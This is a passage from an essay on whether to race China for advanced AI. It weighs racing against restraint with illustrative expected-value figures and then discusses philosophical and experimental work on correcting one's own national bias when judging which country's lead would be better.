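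The result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing alone. If that value were 9, the country would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were more than 10, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, which is the prisoner's dilemma. People who think the lead would last, control would hold and institutions would survive will put a high value on racing alone and find restraint naive, while people who doubt all three will find racing reckless. Much of the disagreement about cooperation with China comes from these judgements and has little to do with how trustworthy China is.

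Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government would race despite a serious risk to humanity. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build it instead. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. An impartial judge probably would not consider the two outcomes equally bad. If life under Chinese domination were worth more than half as much as a good future, stopping would be better, even if we generously assume that an AI under American control always leads to a good future.

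But a country can sometimes keep its lead without being reckless. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by only 1–2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. If that is right, American companies could accept those demands and still be well ahead. The estimate does not cover a halt to AI development, which most supporters want only if China stops too.

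### Better values without a case for racing, and the reverse

Even if the American is right that her values are better, she can be wrong to race. On the starting figures, if racing adds 10 percentage points of catastrophe risk, its expected gain is 4.2 points and its expected loss is 6. She would do better to strengthen the institutions that would control American AI. If the chance that those institutions decide rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected gain would increase by about 2.5 points without a larger lead.

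She could even be right about the full superiority claim, that an American lead would be better for the world than a Chinese one. But racing is justified only if it is also better than the other options, such as an agreement or a slower pace that keeps a smaller lead.

The reverse is also possible. Suppose a country's values are 10 points worse than its rival's, but its laboratories are much better at controlling AI. If the last three probabilities in the table's more favourable cases apply, its worse values make the world about 4.3 points worse off. If its lead also reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, after counting the dangers of the race, that makes the world 6 points better off. An impartial judge should then support its attempt to lead because of its engineers' competence.

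## Correcting for one's own national bias

An American who has concluded that an American AI lead would be better for the world may worry that she would probably believe the opposite if she had grown up in Chengdu, just as intelligent and concerned for other people. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who grew up in a communist family in Montreal, had the same worry about his own politics. In *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000), he imagines identical twins separated at birth, one now a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet, each knows the other's arguments and how to answer them. But each realises that she would hold her sister's faith if they had been raised in each other's homes, and Cohen thinks this should make it harder for both to keep their beliefs.

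The worry about national bias mainly threatens the claim that one's own nation has superior values. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls an influence on a belief irrelevant if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. An American's nationality may give her a special reason to favour Americans, but it has no bearing on which country's lead would be better for everyone.

### When the worry should lower confidence

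Cohen's argument is that it is irrational to believe one thing rather than another without good reason, and that you lack good reason if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than your opponent's. People who believe what they were brought up to believe often have to admit that they disagree with others because of their upbringing, not because they have better grounds, so their beliefs are irrational. Cohen found the argument hard to fault, but he was not sure it was sound, since most people don't regard ordinary religious and political beliefs as irrational.

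The argument doesn't apply to someone whose parents taught her that the earth is round, because she has overwhelming grounds for believing it. An American also has overwhelming grounds for believing that China holds no competitive national elections, but not for a forecast of how the two governments would use AI that does not exist yet.

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, thinks that such discoveries should lower confidence only in some cases. In his example, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then realises she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair her judgement without her noticing. She should trust her calculation less, because she may have broken her own rules of reasoning. But if someone's upbringing gave her different standards from other people's, and she has applied them faithfully, Elga thinks she may keep her confidence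 and consider herself lucky. Schechter, in *Luck, Rationality, and Explanation*, replies that a person whose standards came from something like a coin toss cannot explain why they would be the right ones, and that this should often lower her confidence, even if she has followed them perfectly.

The American could have either problem. If she believes in judging both countries by the same rules but excuses in Washington what she condemns in Beijing, she has broken her own standards, and even Elga would tell her to be less sure. Herrmann's experiments found that attachment to America led people to apply norms inconsistently. But perhaps she grew up valuing free speech most, her counterpart in Chengdu grew up valuing social order most, and both reason consistently from those values. Elga would then let her keep her confidence, while Schechter would probably tell her to lower it.

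Another philosopher, Roger White, thinks the worry is really about disagreement. Cohen studied at Oxford, where he came to accept a distinction between truths that depend only on what words mean and truths that depend on the world. Most of his contemporaries at Harvard rejected it. White thinks Cohen should be troubled that able people disagree with him. Vavova answers that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but people would still have reason to doubt their beliefs. Likewise, an American should take little comfort from living among people who agree with her.

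White also warns that if people had to prove their own reliability on independent grounds, they could believe almost nothing. Vavova proposes a less demanding rule, that people should lower their confidence to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. She imagines volunteers who watch a video, read some data and become convinced that pets help sick elderly patients. The experimenters then tell them that hidden cues in the video primed half of them to read the data that way. A volunteer can't reasonably argue that, since pets do help, she must have been in the other half.

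The American also cannot reply that she was lucky to be born in the country that would lead better. She could point out that Chinese censorship hides a lot of evidence from her counterpart, which is the kind of reason Vavova allows. Cohen, for example, could have worried less if Harvard's professors had been much more charismatic than Oxford's and so more likely to sway their students. But if censorship is also the American's main argument against a Chinese lead, she has to set it aside here. Even if she could use it, it would show only that her counterpart was badly placed to judge, and she might be too if she had read mostly about Chinese failures.

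### A biased belief can still be true

The pilot's plane may have enough fuel even if hypoxia affected her arithmetic. In an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Martijn Boot argues that Cohen's reasoning is fallacious and distinguishes the cause of a belief from the reasons for it. Loyalty may have caused an American's belief in a US lead, but her reasons for the belief could still be good. Knowing the cause can still give grounds to suspect that she weighed those reasons badly.

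Discovering a bias doesn't support the opposite belief. *I can't believe I'm stupid* (Egan and Elga, 2005) argues that a person whose judgement is merely unreliable should hold her conclusions less firmly, while a person whose judgement tends to be wrong should suspend judgement. An American who learns that loyalty has inflated her opinion of a US lead should be less sure of that opinion, but she has no new evidence in favour of a Chinese lead.

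A judge's loyalty to her country makes her verdict in its favor weaker evidence, as an invented example shows. Suppose a loyal judge would conclude "my country is better" with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.7 if it were false. In 100 cases of each kind, she would reach this verdict correctly 90 times and wrongly 70 times. Someone who starts at 50% and learns only her verdict should therefore move to 90 out of 160, or 56%. If a less attached judge with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 reached the same verdict, that person should move to 80 out of 110, or 73%.

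| Judge | Says "my country is better" if true | Says it if false | Chance it is true after that verdict | Chance it is true after the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less attached | 0.8 | 0.3 | 73% | 22% |
| Loyal | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% | 25% |
| Loyal, with a financial interest | 0.95 | 0.85 | 53% | 25% |
| Equally likely to say it either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% |

The loyal judge recognises her country's merits more often than the less attached one, but she also sees merits that aren't there, so her verdict against her country is much stronger evidence than her verdict for it. Four loyal judges who independently favoured their country would together provide about as much evidence as one less attached judge who favoured it, but four colleagues who read the same newspapers are not independent. If a loyal American judge and an equally loyal Chinese judge each choose their own country,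 their verdicts cancel out.

An American can ask herself how likely she would have been to favour a US lead if it were worse for the world. She can only estimate this, but if the answer is "very likely", she should not treat her conclusion as strong evidence that a US lead is better. She can also re-examine her reasons, which someone who hears only her conclusion can't do.

### Five steps, in order

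Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses grey cases, in which learning of an irrelevant influence is worrying but does not justify giving up the belief. He argues that the worry can still be a reason to investigate. An American in this position could take the following steps:

1. **Write down which findings would change your mind, before looking.** Suppose she is 70% confident that a US lead would be better, and is about to read an independent comparison of American and Chinese labs. She thinks there is a 60% chance that it will favour the American ones, which would raise her confidence to 80%. An unfavourable report must then lower it to 55%, because the two results, weighted by their chances, have to average 70%. If she expects to stay at 70% after bad news, she is planning to count only good news.

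2. **Argue the rival's case until the people who hold it accept your statement of it.** If she writes that Chinese officials want China to dominate AI for everyone's benefit, they will reject it, since they usually say that no country should dominate. She should show her version to several Chinese readers, including some who live abroad and can speak more freely.

3. **Consider the opposite.** She writes down reasons why her conclusion might be wrong. In an exercise that *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* describes, participants have to write at least three. She also applies the exchange test to each piece of evidence.

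4. **Get a separate estimate from someone with other loyalties.** She should ask before revealing her own. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that if you consider an adviser your equal on a question, you should give her conclusion the same weight as yours. If the American says 80% and an equally informed Kenyan colleague says 50%, the American should end up at roughly 65%. She may be tempted to dismiss the Kenyan as biased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers*, mentions the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who kept his political views despite Robert Nozick's disagreement partly because he thought Nozick was biased. If she discounts the Kenyan's estimate for loyalty, she has to discount her own in the same way.

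5. **State openly the weight you give compatriots.** She might write that she thinks a US lead would be slightly worse for the world, but that she counts a benefit to an American one and a half times. Readers who reject that weight can redo the sum with their own. Stating it also removes a temptation, because people who won't admit to partiality may let it affect their estimates of the facts instead, for example by doubting that a Chinese lead would do much for Chinese people.

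She has to take the first step before reading the evidence, because afterwards she could choose indicators that suit what she has found.

### How well such methods work

The third step has a long experimental history. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) suggested that several biases come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. In two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality, considering the opposite reduced bias more than instructions to be fair and unbiased did.

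Later results are less encouraging. *Weakening the ideological immune system* (2023) compared asking people to consider the opposite, teaching them about bias, and appealing to social norms. Only the appeal to social norms made people less inclined to seek out information that agreed with them. None of the three significantly changed how people evaluated the evidence once they had it, and evaluating evidence is the harder problem for someone comparing two countries with mixed records.

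*What happened and what proves you wrong?* tested three instructions in a study of reasoning in police investigations with 293 participants. It encouraged some people to try to falsify their beliefs, some to focus on the evidence instead of a particular suspect, and some to do both. None of these instructions helped them judge an innocent suspect's guilt more accurately. Considering the opposite worked slightly better in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*. Among people who had started from a high score for a supplier, it lowered the stated likelihood of using that supplier again from about 74% to 68%, but did not change how they rated its service.

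Training people to avoid bias has a small average effect. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials in educational settings, with 10,941 participants, and found an average improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough for the average trained student to do better than about 60% of untrained ones. Michael Noetel, one of the researchers, says in University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) that hands-on practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain bias. An American would therefore probably gain more from making forecasts about AI labs and checking the results than from reading about motivated reasoning.

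Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, tested 116 students and 56 analysts who help a European government assess risks such as war and pandemics. The analysts' work resembles judging an AI race. The training was a 40-minute session that combined a lecture with a group exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, but the analysts still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. The study had no untrained comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the test. People's ratings of their own bias compared with others' were unrelated to their actual bias, so an American who feels impartial has little reason to trust that feeling.

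None of these experiments measured bias towards one's own country, so they support the five steps only by analogy. They suggest that the third step should help a little, but that nobody should rely on it alone.

### When pay and loyalty favour the same answer

An engineer who owns shares in an American AI company has both a patriotic and a financial motive to believe in a US lead. Because both favour the same answer, she can't easily tell which is affecting her. A Huawei researcher whose budget depends on China's drive for self-reliance has the same problem, as does an official in either country whose department would grow if the race intensified.

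Swapping the countries' names may not reveal a commercial motive. The engineer might judge both governments by the same rules and still overrate any policy that holds back her employer's competitors. A more useful test would be whether she would support the same chip controls if they mainly helped a rival American company. She could also ask what she would have to do if she changed her mind about the race. If she would have to resign, she has a strong motive to keep her current view.

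For the fourth step, she needs an adviser whose employer and nationality both differ from hers. She should disclose her shares along with the weight she gives compatriots. Critics of the AI race can have conflicts of interest too. A writer who has built a career on opposing it might lose readers by admitting that an American lead was the safest option.

### Correcting too far

People who know about a bias sometimes overcompensate. In an experiment by Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), participants did a task that brought certain character traits to mind, then an apparently unrelated task in which they made a judgement to which those traits were relevant. Their judgements normally shifted towards the traits, but shifted away from them when the researchers reminded participants of the first task.

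An American who remembers how patriotic her schooling was might similarly start to rate America lower on everything, and hostility to her own government could have the same effect. If she then had a 0.9 probability of concluding that a US lead was worse when it was, and a 0.7 probability of concluding this when it wasn't, her verdict would be no stronger evidence than the loyal judge's.

Some people abandon a belief because of who else holds it. An American may become less sure that a US lead is good for the world when she hears Trump call for one. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company* (Piovarchy, 2023) discusses this sort of unwelcome agreement and, as its title makes clear, advises ignoring it. If Trump would call for an American lead whether or not it was good for the world, his call is not evidence either way, as in the last row of the table.

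Another mistake is to treat unequal records as equal. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* suggests that considering the opposite may work because people split the difference between two possibilities instead of choosing one. That helps someone who started out too extreme. But someone becomes less accurate if they look at V-Dem's very different scores for American and Chinese democracy and conclude only that both countries have their problems. The American should correct the judgements that her loyalty could have affected. It could easily have affected her forecast of how a future president would treat Kenya, but not V-Dem's scores.

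### Understanding China without trusting it

The American journalist Robert Wright thinks psychology is the main obstacle to governing AI. In his 2026 book *The God Test*, he argues for "cognitive empathy", which the host of the Sinica Podcast explains as working out what is going on in another person's mind, as distinct from sharing their feelings. The podcast episode is titled *But China!*, after the talking point Wright considers most likely to lead people astray.

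According to The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve*, cognitive empathy towards China means recognising that each country feels threatened by the other. Wright also wants the United States to stop trying to remake other countries, and to pursue "organic transparency" through close economic and scientific ties. These ties would make it easier for Americans to follow Abbe's recommendation and learn what Chinese people think instead of imagining it.

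Suppose Beijing refuses to let foreign inspectors into a large data centre. An American might conclude that China is hiding a weapon. With some cognitive empathy, she would also investigate whether Chinese officials fear, as American officials probably would in their place, that inspectors would steal designs or identify targets.

Someone could object that understanding a rival is not the same as trusting it. The Chinese officials might sincerely fear espionage and also be hiding a weapon. If the American studied the CCP's aims more closely, she might find them worse than she had thought. People can also use their understanding of how others think to deceive them, a problem Wright and his host discuss on Sinica Podcast.

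Wright can accept all of this, because cognitive empathy does not require taking promises on trust, and greater transparency would reduce the need for trust. But close scientific ties would make it easier for Chinese labs to copy American work, and people who want a long American lead will see that as a serious drawback.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, argued to Wright that making AI safe may require help from powerful AI, so a lead could allow time for caution at a critical point, perhaps three to six months in 2028 or 2029. Wright was not convinced. Even a government that accepts the argument has to predict how Beijing would respond to its lead, and it will probably predict badly if it assumes that Beijing sees American intentions as harmless.
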